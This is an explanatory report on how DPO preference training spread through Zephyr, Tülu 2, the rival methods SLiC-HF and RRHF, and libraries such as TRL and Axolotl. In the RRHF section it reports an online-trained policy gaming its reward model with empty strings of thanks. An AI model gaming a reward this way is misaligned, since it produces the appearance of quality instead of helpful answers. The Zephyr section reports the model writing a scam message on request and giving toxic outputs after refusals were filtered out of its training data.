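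Hugging Face added its DPO trainer to TRL in version 0.5.0, in the summer of 2023. The release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, list five DPO contributions, including the trainer itself and fixes for faulty logging and for batches placed on the wrong device. Kashif Rasul, who later co-authored Zephyr, made four of the five.

No DPO model attracted much attention in the weeks that followed. In *Life after DPO*, a lecture for Stanford students, Lambert (2024) describes mid-2023 as a transition period with several strong open models, none of which "markedly shifted the narrative". The models that made DPO popular came more than four months after the paper. Lambert elsewhere attributes the delay to the time people needed to find the right data and settings, especially the learning rate.

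### Zephyr

Zephyr-7B-β, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, provided both. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size. They first trained it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then used TRL's DPO trainer to train it on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different language models. GPT-4 rated every answer on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, so no human had to compare them. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than using the worst, because this gave more varied and more difficult pairs.

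*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports using the dataset, which was not made for DPO, to train reward models. It then reports using one of these models to select the best of several answers and for reinforcement learning. Anyone with a working PPO program could have trained a chatbot on the same ratings, but DPO took the least compute. Zephyr's runs took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

Zephyr's DPO stage used a learning rate of 5e-7, which many practitioners would have taken for a typing error. Zephyr's SFT stage used a rate 40 times higher, and the usual default in machine learning, according to Interconnects, is 3e-4, which is 600 times higher. But the DPO paper's default was only twice as high, so a developer who copied the paper's settings would already have been close. The people who had trouble may have been those who carried over habits from SFT.

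It is hard to say how much of the result came from the learning rate and how much from the data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, writes in Interconnects that the low rate was clearly necessary for scaling DPO, but he suspects that something about UltraFeedback also helped. In a partial test from his 2024 lecture, DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons gave a small improvement, and DPO on UltraFeedback gave larger ones with the same 13-billion-parameter model. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback appeared only shortly before Zephyr, so part of the delay after the DPO trainer's release may have been a wait for a better base model and better data.

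Tunstall and colleagues report Zephyr's results mainly on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and which Meta trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons, slightly below Llama 2 Chat's 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

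The most informative experiment in the paper keeps the base model fixed and varies the training:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO could not replace SFT. Without SFT, the model failed to learn the format of a conversation and filled its answers with stray formatting marks. In the third row, training on UltraFeedback's best answers without the rejected ones made the model worse. The gain from DPO therefore came from the contrast within each pair, not merely from exposure to good answers. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval it was 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2, too small to detect. The final model, after three passes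 of DPO, did clearly better.

The extra passes overfitted the data, judging by the loss on held-out pairs. According to the training log, this loss reached its lowest point, about 0.50, a fifth of the way through the first pass and ended at 0.75, worse than the 0.69 of a policy before any DPO training. The model still ordered 78% of the held-out pairs correctly, so it must have been very confident about some of the pairs it got wrong. The benchmark scores did not suffer, and Tunstall and colleagues chose three passes because that model scored highest. Interconnects cautions that differences of this size on MT-Bench are often within the noise.

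### Tülu 2

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the recipe would work on a much larger model. It came out on 17 November 2023, less than a month after the Zephyr paper. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on its own SFT data, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings: β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7, batches of 32 and three passes.

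The settings worked at every size, which Ivison and colleagues call surprising. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the final 70-billion-parameter model came from the team's first run to converge at that size, and that a first run had never succeeded before in his career. Nothing comparable existed for PPO in 2023. *Tulu 3* (2024) again used a learning rate of 5e-7 for its 8-billion-parameter model, and used 2e-7 for its 70-billion-parameter model.

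Tülu 2 used Zephyr's recipe but not TRL. The team had free access to Google's TPU chips and ran its own DPO code, based on EasyLM, a training framework written in JAX rather than PyTorch. This is one of the clearer pieces of evidence about library integration in DPO's early history, because it shows that a skilled team with its own training program did not need the library's trainer. Interconnects estimates that adding DPO to an existing program takes four to six lines for the loss, plus some logging. A trainer could still have determined whether a small team without such a program used DPO.

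The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU machine. Lambert later said that a PPO policy and reward model of that size barely fit on such a machine, so DPO's lower memory use mattered even to a well-equipped group.

Training with DPO improved some abilities and damaged one:

| Model size | MT-Bench, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval | TydiQA (multilingual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
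| 7 billion | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9% → 85.1% | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9% → 89.5% | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6% → 95.1% | 53.6 → 35.8 |

Scores for factual knowledge, reasoning and coding mostly moved by a few points or less. At 70 billion parameters, the multilingual score fell so much that the average over the paper's seven main tests dropped from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the mostly English data caused the multilingual loss, and suggest adding other languages.

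Tülu 2 replicates Zephyr on another family of models with different code, but not fully independently. Lambert co-wrote both papers, and both acknowledge advice from Rafael Rafailov and Eric Mitchell, two of DPO's inventors. Some of the knowledge that made DPO work may have spread through these contacts before it appeared in any public recipe.

### The evidence at the end of 2023

The reasons both teams give for using DPO are about convenience, and neither chose it because a controlled comparison had favored it. Ivison and colleagues say they used it "due to the simplicity of its implementation", and list a comparison with PPO at scale as future work. Tunstall and colleagues emphasize that DPO needed no human annotation in their setup and no text generation during training. Both teams also cite the original DPO paper, whose results presumably reassured them.

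Their own results could not settle the matter either. Zephyr's paper compares it with Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models that had used PPO, which scored 6.19 on MT-Bench. But Xwin-LM started from Llama 2 and Zephyr from the stronger Mistral 7B, and Zephyr's SFT model had already scored 6.64 before DPO. Tülu 2 also indicates how much the starting point mattered. Its Llama 2 model of about Zephyr's size used the same preference data and nearly the same DPO settings, but it scored 6.27, more than a point lower than Zephyr, and gained nothing on MT-Bench from DPO. At 70 billion parameters, where Tülu 2 and Xwin-LM both started from Llama 2, Tülu 2 scored higher on MT-Bench (7.89 against 7.53) and Xwin-LM slightly higher on AlpacaEval (95.8% against 95.1%). But their SFT data differed, and Xwin-LM's developers had published few details.

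GPT-4 also rated the UltraFeedback answers used for training and scored the models on both chat benchmarks, so a model that learned GPT-4's preferences would do well whether or not people shared them. Interconnects calls this a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues name it as their main limitation, along with GPT-4's known preference for long answers. Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers averaged about two and a half times the length of GPT-4's. Tülu 2's were much shorter. At 7 billion parameters, DPO lengthened them by only about 15%, while the win rate rose by 11 points, so length is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

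Ivison and colleagues also found direct contamination. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so they left that test out of their comparisons. Zephyr's paper had included it, and Zephyr had the highest score of any 7-billion-parameter model in the paper's table.

Developers did have good evidence for a narrower claim, that a few hours of DPO with these settings on a fixed base model made a chatbot that GPT-4 preferred to its SFT version. The result held up on a second family of models. That was enough for developers choosing between DPO and no preference training, but those who could choose between DPO and PPO were less convinced. Lambert wrote in November 2023 that he had not heard of any company using DPO for a commercial model, and that at least one had tried it and decided against it. He also noted in his lecture that Starling,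 a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, soon scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, well above Zephyr. Starling also used new preference data, so its score, like Zephyr's, was not a fair test of the training methods, and controlled comparisons came later.

### Zephyr and safety

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO partly as a contribution to safe and controllable AI, and their dialogue experiment used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Tunstall and colleagues had a narrower aim for Zephyr, the model that made DPO popular. They state that they were concerned with helpfulness and did not consider whether it would produce harmful text or give illegal advice.

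They also removed some caution from the training data. A first version, trained on the full set of GPT-3.5 dialogues, tended to open its replies with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team filtered out dialogues with such replies. Similar filtering was already popular among open developers, some of whom released "uncensored" models, and many users had complained that Llama 2 Chat refused too much. On Zephyr's model card, Hugging Face explains that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text on request. An earlier version of the card, *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, included a restriction that people should use the model only for education and research, which is not in the later card.

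Ivison and colleagues measured the difference with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful statements about particular groups. A classifier judged 64% of Zephyr's responses toxic, compared with 0.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO and 0% for Llama 2 Chat. Zephyr and Tülu 2 had the same preference data and almost the same DPO settings, so DPO can't explain the gap. SFT accounted for most of Tülu 2's reduction in toxicity, lowering the rate from 77% for the Llama 2 base model to 7% before DPO reduced it further. Nobody published a ToxiGen score for Zephyr before its DPO stage, so it is unclear whether DPO made that model more or less toxic.

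The Zephyr paper includes a small example of how a model can behave after preference training without safety data. When asked to write a scam text message, the SFT model wrote one that requested bank details. The DPO model wrote a more polished one and added a disclaimer that it was fake and for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues suggest including examples of harmful requests in the DPO stage, which would have required different preference pairs but no change to the method.

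## SLiC-HF and RRHF: similar methods from the same spring that spread less

DPO was one of three methods from the spring of 2023 that replaced PPO with a short loss function on ranked answers. Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University released RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) in April. A Google team released SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) on 17 May, twelve days before the DPO paper. Few developers of open models adopted either. Because both resembled DPO and appeared at almost the same time, they are the best available comparison for explaining its success.

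### How the losses differ from DPO's

SLiC-HF extends a 2022 method that trained models to give more probability to summaries resembling a human-written one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. For each pair they minimise

loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ · log π(target)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. The first part is a hinge loss. It shrinks steadily as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and it reaches zero once their log-probabilities differ by δ, which the team set to 1. The second part is ordinary SFT on a target answer, with weight λ. It keeps the policy near its starting point, so SLiC-HF needs no reference model.

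RRHF can rank any number of answers to a prompt. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, usually took four from the model and two from the dataset, then scored all six with a reward model. The loss uses p, the policy's average log-probability per token, and adds up a term for every pair of answers in the list:

p(y) = log π(y) / number of tokens in y

loss = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log π(best)

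This is a hinge loss without a margin, plus SFT on the highest-scoring answer.

Both losses depend on the policy's probabilities themselves, while DPO's depends on how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For instance, in the example pair from the previous section, the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected answer −58 before training. Suppose the chosen answer has 30 tokens and the rejected answer has 40.

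| Loss on the pair, before any training | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, hinge part | max(0, 1 + 45 − 58) | 0 |
| RRHF, ranking part | max(0, −1.45 + 1.50) | 0.05 |
| DPO | −log σ(0) | 0.69 |

SLiC-HF's hinge loss is zero for this pair, because the model already gives the chosen answer a log-probability 13 higher than the rejected one, far more than the margin. Much of that gap exists because the rejected answer is longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Per token, the rejected answer is slightly more likely, so RRHF's loss is above zero. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, whichever answer was more likely at first.

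RRHF's SFT term also counters a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. SLiC-HF's SFT term does this less directly, because its target can differ from the chosen answer.

### Evidence against PPO

All three teams compared their methods with PPO and asked people to judge the results.

| | SLiC-HF | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
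| Model | T5-large, 0.77 billion parameters | Alpaca, 7 billion | GPT-J, 6 billion |
| PPO baseline | OpenAI's 2020 summaries, from a model with 6 billion parameters | PPO on the same model | PPO on the same model |
| Human judgments | Preferred to PPO 66% of the time | 27 wins, 48 ties, 25 losses | Preferred to PPO 58% of the time |

SLiC-HF has the most striking result, since its model was about eight times smaller than OpenAI's. But Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves, which they called a non-trivial task, and they used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to select the small model's training pairs. Its summaries also averaged 37 words against 33 for OpenAI's, and among summaries of similar length the two systems did about equally well. When the team replaced the ranking model, which compares two summaries at a time, with a reward model that scores one at a time, the win rate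 dropped to 56%, which was not statistically significant.

Yuan and colleagues trained their own PPO baseline, using settings that the trlX project had chosen for a different model. On their reward model, Alpaca scored −1.18 before preference training and −1.03 after either PPO or the main version of RRHF. A version of RRHF with a different sampling method scored −0.96. The human judgments are close to a draw, although the paper describes them as a win for RRHF.

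The DPO paper covered more tasks than either of the others, and its sentiment experiment was the most careful test of how well a method optimized the RLHF objective. Unlike RRHF, though, it had no working PPO model for dialogue. It cited neither SLiC-HF nor RRHF, so it gave no direct evidence that DPO was the best of the three. A developer who read all three papers in June 2023 could reasonably have chosen any of the three methods. This counts against the idea that stronger published results gave DPO its early lead.

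### Training on an existing dataset

All three losses take little code. Yuan and colleagues say that RRHF adds 30 lines to an SFT program. SLiC-HF and RRHF can also train with one model in memory, while standard DPO needs two. RRHF uses more memory per prompt, though, because it processes several answers together. But the losses were only part of the work, and DPO had the advantage in the other steps.

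Zhao and colleagues tried SLiC-HF directly on OpenAI's preference pairs and found it almost as easy as SFT. But the summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, so the team used a ranking model they had trained to select a good checkpoint. For the version they compared with PPO, they generated eight summaries for each post, used the ranking model to run a knockout tournament among them, and used each match as a preference pair.

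The ranking model scored the direct version's summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time, the tournament version's 86%, and the SFT model's 45%. The gap between the direct and tournament versions is hard to interpret because the same ranking model had selected the tournament version's training pairs.

RRHF depended even more on newly sampled answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca only on the two answers per prompt in Anthropic's dataset, its reward fell from −1.18 to −1.31. The data may have contributed more to this drop than the loss function, since even the dataset's preferred answers averaged −1.24, worse than Alpaca's own. Adding answers sampled from Alpaca raised the reward to −1.03. Sampling took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, about as long as training.

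The team also tried an online version, in which the current policy wrote new answers during training. The reward jumped to 0.34, but the answers became friendly, empty strings of thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty fixed this and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO's, but it required the reference model that the team had wanted to avoid.

A fairer comparison of the losses came in September 2023 from a Google team that included most of SLiC-HF's inventors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained the same T5-large model with each loss, both on existing pairs and on new pairs sampled from the SFT model. They also tested a modified hinge loss that, like DPO's, measures changes from a reference model. Google's PaLM 2 then compared the outputs with the datasets' own answers:

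| Loss | Reddit, existing pairs | Reddit, new pairs | Dialogue, existing pairs | Dialogue, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.7% | 69.0% | 24.0% | 39.6% |
| SLiC hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 15.7% | 30.7% |
| Hinge with reference model | 66.6% | 68.5% | 22.9% | 36.0% |

On existing preference pairs, DPO beat the original hinge loss by seven or eight points, and adding a reference model to the hinge loss closed most of that gap. The reference model therefore seems to matter more than the exact shape of the loss. Human judges showed no clear preference between DPO's loss and the modified hinge loss when both used the team's best sampling method.

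These results may understate SLiC-HF's performance. The default settings correspond to a margin of 20, while the original paper used 1, and Liu and colleagues dropped the SFT term after finding that it made little difference. They were also promoting a new sampling method, which beat all the versions in the table. DPO also did much better on dialogue with new pairs, so using an existing dataset meant weaker results. Still, a developer with a public dataset and no reward model had a practical reason to prefer DPO.

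### Code and models

The SLiC-HF paper does not link to any code. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a general recipe for T5, an openly available model, but they trained the model in T5X, a Google framework written in JAX. Most open developers in 2023 were training LLaMA-style models in PyTorch, so they would have had to write their own version.

RRHF was much easier to obtain. Yuan and colleagues published their code along with a chatbot called Wombat. According to the project's repository, GanjinZero's *Wombat* (2023), the weights came out on 13 April, six months before Zephyr. The team had collected answers from ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model, LLaMA and Alpaca, and had ChatGPT score them. UltraFeedback later used a similar method.

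On 80 test questions, Wombat beat Alpaca 616 to 567 and a version of Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's answers 612 to 574, but lost to ChatGPT 669 to 548. The data's license ruled out commercial use. By June 2026, the GitHub repository had 806 stars but hadn't changed in more than two years, according to OpenTrain's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant*, a page that compares research code.

DPO has been used far more widely than SLiC-HF or RRHF. Lambert names Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or its variants. No comparably prominent model appears to have been trained with either of the other two methods.

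### The hinge option in TRL

In late 2023, TRL 0.7.3 added a hinge loss to its DPO trainer, which let developers try a version of SLiC by setting one argument, `loss_type="hinge"`. Hugging Face's release notes, *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, credit the change to Kashif Rasul, who had also contributed the trainer.

Hugging Face's option uses the modified hinge loss from Liu and colleagues, which, unlike the original SLiC-HF, has a reference model and no SFT term. It therefore offers none of SLiC-HF's memory savings over DPO.

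Other libraries copied the code. PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* is a hinge loss adapted from TRL's, and Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, has a DPO loss with the same option. Examples of models trained with the hinge loss are harder to find. In *slic-hf*, a small research reproduction, the developer somvy trained GPT-2 on film reviews with the hinge loss, DPO's standard loss and several others, using a dataset of 3,600 pairs.

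The hinge option comes close to a natural experiment. Anyone with a working DPO script could switch losses without changing the model, the data or the rest of the code, yet hardly anyone seems to have done so in a published model. Library support was clearly not enough to make the method spread. But the option is a poor guide to what would have happened if TRL had offered SLiC-HF first, because it arrived after Zephyr had made DPO popular, it was not the default, and the best available comparison showed no advantage over DPO.

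By 2026, Hugging Face's *Training customization* used the hinge loss as its worked example of how to write a new loss for the DPO trainer.

### Rival explanations

Lambert considers SLiC-HF the first modern method of this kind and writes that it failed to catch on "due to a combination of factors". He adds that it is always tricky to untangle why research methods are adopted. The three methods differed in several ways, so no single cause can be isolated, but some explanations fit the history better than others.

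Both methods got attention early on, so obscurity is a weak explanation for why they spread less than DPO. *SLiC-HF* ranked third among Hugging Face's papers of the day when it came out, and Yuan and colleagues presented RRHF at NeurIPS 2023, which also accepted DPO. DPO had a memorable subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Yuan and colleagues had made a similar point in April, reporting that their trained policy picked the preferred answer in 62% of pairs, compared with 68% for the reward model used to train it. DPO's catchier presentation may have helped it, but the record contains no measure of how much.

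The lack of a public recipe could explain why SLiC-HF spread less, but not why RRHF did, since RRHF's Wombat model came with code, data and weights before DPO existed. RRHF lacked an impressive model. Zephyr benefited from Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, neither of which was available when RRHF came out in April. RRHF could have ranked all four of UltraFeedback's answers to each prompt, but nobody trained a well-known model that way.

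DPO's link to the RLHF objective is a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues, writing partly about their own earlier work, said that SLiC and RRHF "lack theoretical understanding". The teams behind Zephyr and Tülu 2 gave convenience as their reason for choosing DPO, so theory may have mattered to them only indirectly. The derivation puts the reference model into DPO's loss, and the reference model improved the hinge loss in the September comparison.

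The derivation also gave researchers a common framework, and SLiC continued to appear in research papers, though largely as a method related to DPO, which had overtaken it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and SLiC as the same formula with different convex functions. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the name SLiC for the version with a reference model, and *AMaPO* (2025) still includes SLiC as a baseline, in the form of a hinge variation of DPO.

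The timing fits well with the idea that SLiC-HF and RRHF spread less because they lacked a maintained trainer. DPO had one in TRL by the end of the summer of 2023, when RRHF had only its inventors' repository and SLiC-HF had no public code. But Rasul chose to contribute DPO even though RRHF's code had been public since April. He may have seen the same advantages in DPO that other developers saw, in which case the trainer was partly a result of DPO's appeal. His choice may also have been luck, and a different one would have given the Zephyr team a different tool.

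## TRL and Axolotl: how one trainer reaches many users

Rasul's DPO trainer began as pull request 416 to TRL, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the library. Many developers now run the trainer through other tools without opening TRL's code. A method passes through several projects before it reaches those users, and each project's maintainers decide whether to support it.

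### What a method gains inside TRL

A method added to TRL inherits a lot of existing engineering. In August 2026, Hugging Face described each trainer as a light wrapper around its general Transformers trainer, with built-in support for DeepSpeed and FSDP, two systems for splitting a model across GPUs. The trainers also share data formats. The examples for DPO and for reward models load the same copy of UltraFeedback, so a developer who has prepared preference pairs for one can try the other by changing little more than the trainer's name.

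Behind this common interface, the maintainers keep each trainer's code separate and often copy code from one trainer to another. Quentin Gallouédec, who according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* later refactored Rasul's trainer, explained why in a January 2025 comment preserved in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*. The team had tried several times to build a common base for its trainers, but the shared code tended to add more complexity than it removed. Copying lets the maintainers change one method without breaking another, but they have to make many improvements separately in every trainer.

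They also deal with problems that a developer working alone might never trace, or might blame on the training method. While testing a faster text generator that same month, Gallouédec found that its default 16-bit precision seemed to make results significantly worse. He switched it to 32 bits, and the program still ran 2.2 times as fast as it had without the new generator.

TRL supports some methods through settings of an existing trainer instead of a separate one. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed 16 trainers for TRL, which it advertises as supporting 75 methods, probably because many methods need only different settings. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* groups papers by the trainer that runs their methods. For the Lite PPO method, for example, Hugging Face gives settings that change how the GRPO trainer scales rewards and averages the loss.

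### Axolotl's configuration file

Axolotl is an open-source tool that trains models from a configuration file, so its users need not write Python. Its developers state in Axolotl's *RLHF (Beta)* that they rely on TRL for preference training and wrap its trainers. Somebody who already has a file for SFT can switch to DPO with a few lines:

```yaml
rl: dpo
datasets:
  - path: Intel/orca_dpo_pairs
    split: train
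    type: chatml.intel
```

The first line selects the method, `path` names a public dataset, and the last line sets how Axolotl reads it. The prompts in this dataset are in a column called "question", while other datasets use "instruction" or "prompt". Axolotl has built-in converters for more than a dozen such layouts. The rest of the file specifies the base model, the learning rate and other settings.

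Axolotl also turns on a memory-saving feature of TRL by default. If the user trains with LoRA, TRL can switch off the added layers to compute the reference model's probabilities, which saves the 14 GB that a separate 7-billion-parameter reference model would take.

The file holds the settings, so anyone who shares it also shares the recipe. Users soon began sharing such material. In February 2024, JohanWork (2024) offered in *DPO with Axolotl* to write a notebook on the subject for another developer's collection, and that developer replied that he had just made one.

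Axolotl's developers added methods in a different order from TRL's. The 2024 dates below are estimates based on the changelog in Safety's *Axolotl*, where some neighbouring entries have dates in their titles. The 2025 announcements come from Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*.

| Method | Support in Axolotl |
|---|---|
| DPO | By about January 2024 |
| ORPO | About March 2024 |
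| KTO | About May 2024 |
| Reward modelling | In the code by late 2024, announced in January 2025 |
| GRPO | Announced in February 2025 |
| PPO | Still "not yet supported" in March 2025 |

Axolotl supported DPO first, together with two variants that ran in the same TRL trainer. Its users could run DPO about a year before the developers announced support for training a reward model, which PPO-based RLHF requires. TRL had offered trainers for both reward models and PPO since 2023. In March 2025, Axolotl's *RLHF (Beta)* still listed PPO as unsupported. By June 2026, Axolotl's list of methods was longer but still did not include PPO.

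People who trained models only through Axolotl could not use TRL's PPO trainer, so they adopted DPO partly because PPO was unavailable to them. Axolotl's developers may have left PPO out because few users wanted it or because it was difficult to support. The changelog does not show which.

ORPO reached TRL's shared code less directly. Some weeks after its first appearance, the changelog lists an "ORPO Trainer replacement", and Axolotl's *core.trainers.trl* now describes the ORPO trainer as an extension of TRL's. The developers apparently wrote their own version first, then adopted TRL's. ORPO was simple enough for them to add without waiting for TRL, but they still preferred not to maintain the code themselves.

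New options in TRL do not reach Axolotl automatically. When TRL 0.29 let users combine several DPO losses, Axolotl still needed matching settings, which *DPO support loss types* (BrownianNotion, 2026) proposed adding in March 2026.

A configuration file also cannot make every method equally easy to use. To train with GRPO, Axolotl users have to supply a reward function in Python and start a separate program that generates text, neither of which DPO requires. The documentation's GRPO example uses four GPUs, two for generation and two for training.

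### LLaMA-Factory, Unsloth and hosted training

LLaMA-Factory, another popular fine-tuning tool, also depends on TRL. In a March 2026 comparison of training libraries, Hugging Face listed LLaMA-Factory's support for DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO as running "via TRL". LLaMA-Factory's developers therefore offered their users PPO through TRL, so wrapping it was at least possible.

Unsloth speeds up training and reduces memory use. The example code in its *Reinforcement Learning* page, from April 2025, imports TRL's DPO trainer and modifies it. The same page offers a notebook for reproducing Zephyr's DPO stage. In June 2026 Unsloth still had a page on DPO, KTO and ORPO.

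Hosted services remove the need to own or set up a GPU. Users can run TRL this way through Hugging Face Jobs, which runs programs on rented machines. Hugging Face's *Agent Skill*, from December 2025, gives an AI coding agent instructions for running SFT, DPO, GRPO or reward modelling on Jobs. DPO was still among the methods in May 2026, according to skills.sh's *huggingface-llm-trainer*. By contrast, the managed training service Tinker offered only basic operations in the March 2026 comparison, and users had to build DPO from them.

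EleutherAI, a research group, added DPO and KTO to GPT-NeoX, its own library for training large models, because it considered TRL inefficient. EleutherAI's *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* still reused the Zephyr settings for its speed tests, so those settings spread beyond TRL's trainer, as they had with Tülu 2.

### Two tiers in TRL 1.0

By early 2026, many projects depended on TRL. Hugging Face explains that renaming an argument or changing a default value could immediately break something in Axolotl or Unsloth. Version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, divided the library into a stable tier and an experimental one.

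The stable tier started with trainers for SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. Programs that use them should keep working until the next major version. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in the other tier may change or disappear in any release, and that maintainers may not fix its bugs.

A method normally starts in the experimental tier, where its contributors add tests and an example. To move up, it needs a stable interface and "clear interest or adoption from the community". The maintainers weigh usage against upkeep, so a method can qualify if more people use it or if the maintainers find a way to make it easier to maintain.

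Stable status is only a rough sign of a method's popularity. RLOO may have benefited from needing little extra maintenance, since large parts of its code match GRPO's almost line for line. KTO was experimental in March and had moved into the main package by August, after a series of changes that brought its code closer to DPO's. Gallouédec counted 12 of these changes in one release.

The tiers can also preserve an early lead. Users choosing between two similar methods have good reason to prefer the one whose updates are less likely to break their existing programs, and each such choice adds to the usage that justifies keeping that method stable. DPO could therefore keep its lead over an experimental method that worked just as well.

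### What downloads and stars measure

The March 2026 comparison also gives popularity figures. The table shows six of the comparison's nine libraries, and its last column lists the preference methods each one offers ready-made.

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Preference methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | DPO |
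| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | None |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | None |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | DPO, KTO, ORPO |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | DPO |

TRL had more than 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF, but less than twice as many stars. LLaMA-Factory had nearly four times as many stars as TRL, but under 1% as many downloads. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to the number of users, and probably both are.

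The download figures come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and they count installations, not people. A company whose automated tests reinstall a library 100 times a day adds about 3,000 downloads a month, almost as many as OpenRLHF's total. Some of torchtune's downloads may come from automated reinstalls like these, since it had not had a new release for 11 months.

Other habits lower the count. Installing a library directly from GitHub adds nothing to its PyPI total, and many people can use a container image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs) after the library is installed in it once. Axolotl recommends its own image as less prone to errors. LLaMA-Factory's count could be low because many of its users install it from GitHub. Those installations may still download TRL from PyPI, which would raise TRL's count.

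Stars have a different weakness, because a star is a public bookmark that takes one click, and the person who gives it may never run the software.

Even an exact count of TRL's users would not show how many used DPO, because people who only want SFT install the same package. The figures also date from 2026, nearly three years after the DPO trainer came out and more than a year after GRPO brought in new users, so they cannot show what happened in 2023.

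Private use is even harder to observe. Hugging Face says that most deployments of TRL are private. Axolotl sends some data to its developers by default, but the developers list only basic system information, model types and error rates, and don't mention the training method.

The last column of the table is more informative about DPO. Five of the nine libraries had ready-made preference training, and DPO was the only method that all five offered. In OpenRLHF and torchtune, it was the only such method. Several separate groups of developers had decided that DPO was worth supporting, which is true however downloads are counted.

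### Counting models by their tags

Tags on published models are a closer measure of how much each method is used. Around the end of 2023, TRL 0.7.5 began adding them automatically to models uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub, Hugging Face's public model library. According to the company's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*, models from the DPO trainer received the tag `trl-dpo`, and models from the SFT trainer received `trl-sft`.

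Counting these tags by month would in principle show how quickly DPO spread, but the published figure is not broken down by method or date. When version 1.0 came out, qgallouedec reported that the Hub had over 130,000 public models trained with TRL. TRL's downloads in a single month were about 23 times that number, so most installations evidently do not lead to a public model.

Counting models by tag would also have problems. The tags arrived after Zephyr, so they cannot show whether use of DPO rose when the DPO trainer came out that summer. At first, TRL added them only when the user uploaded the model through the trainer. Hugging Face's *DPO important fixes* announced a later version that tagged models in other cases too, which would make DPO appear to grow even if its use had stayed the same. Axolotl needed a separate change before it tagged its DPO models. The naming scheme also changed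 at some point. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* finds KTO models by separate `kto` and `trl` tags, so a search for names in the original style could miss them.

A tag also does not always identify the method. Version 0.7.5 also added IPO and an early form of KTO as loss options within the DPO trainer. Since TRL labelled models by trainer, a model trained with either loss could carry the tag `trl-dpo`. A model trained with separate code, such as Tülu 2, would carry no TRL tag. Tag counts also count a developer once for every trial run uploaded and miss companies that train models for private use.

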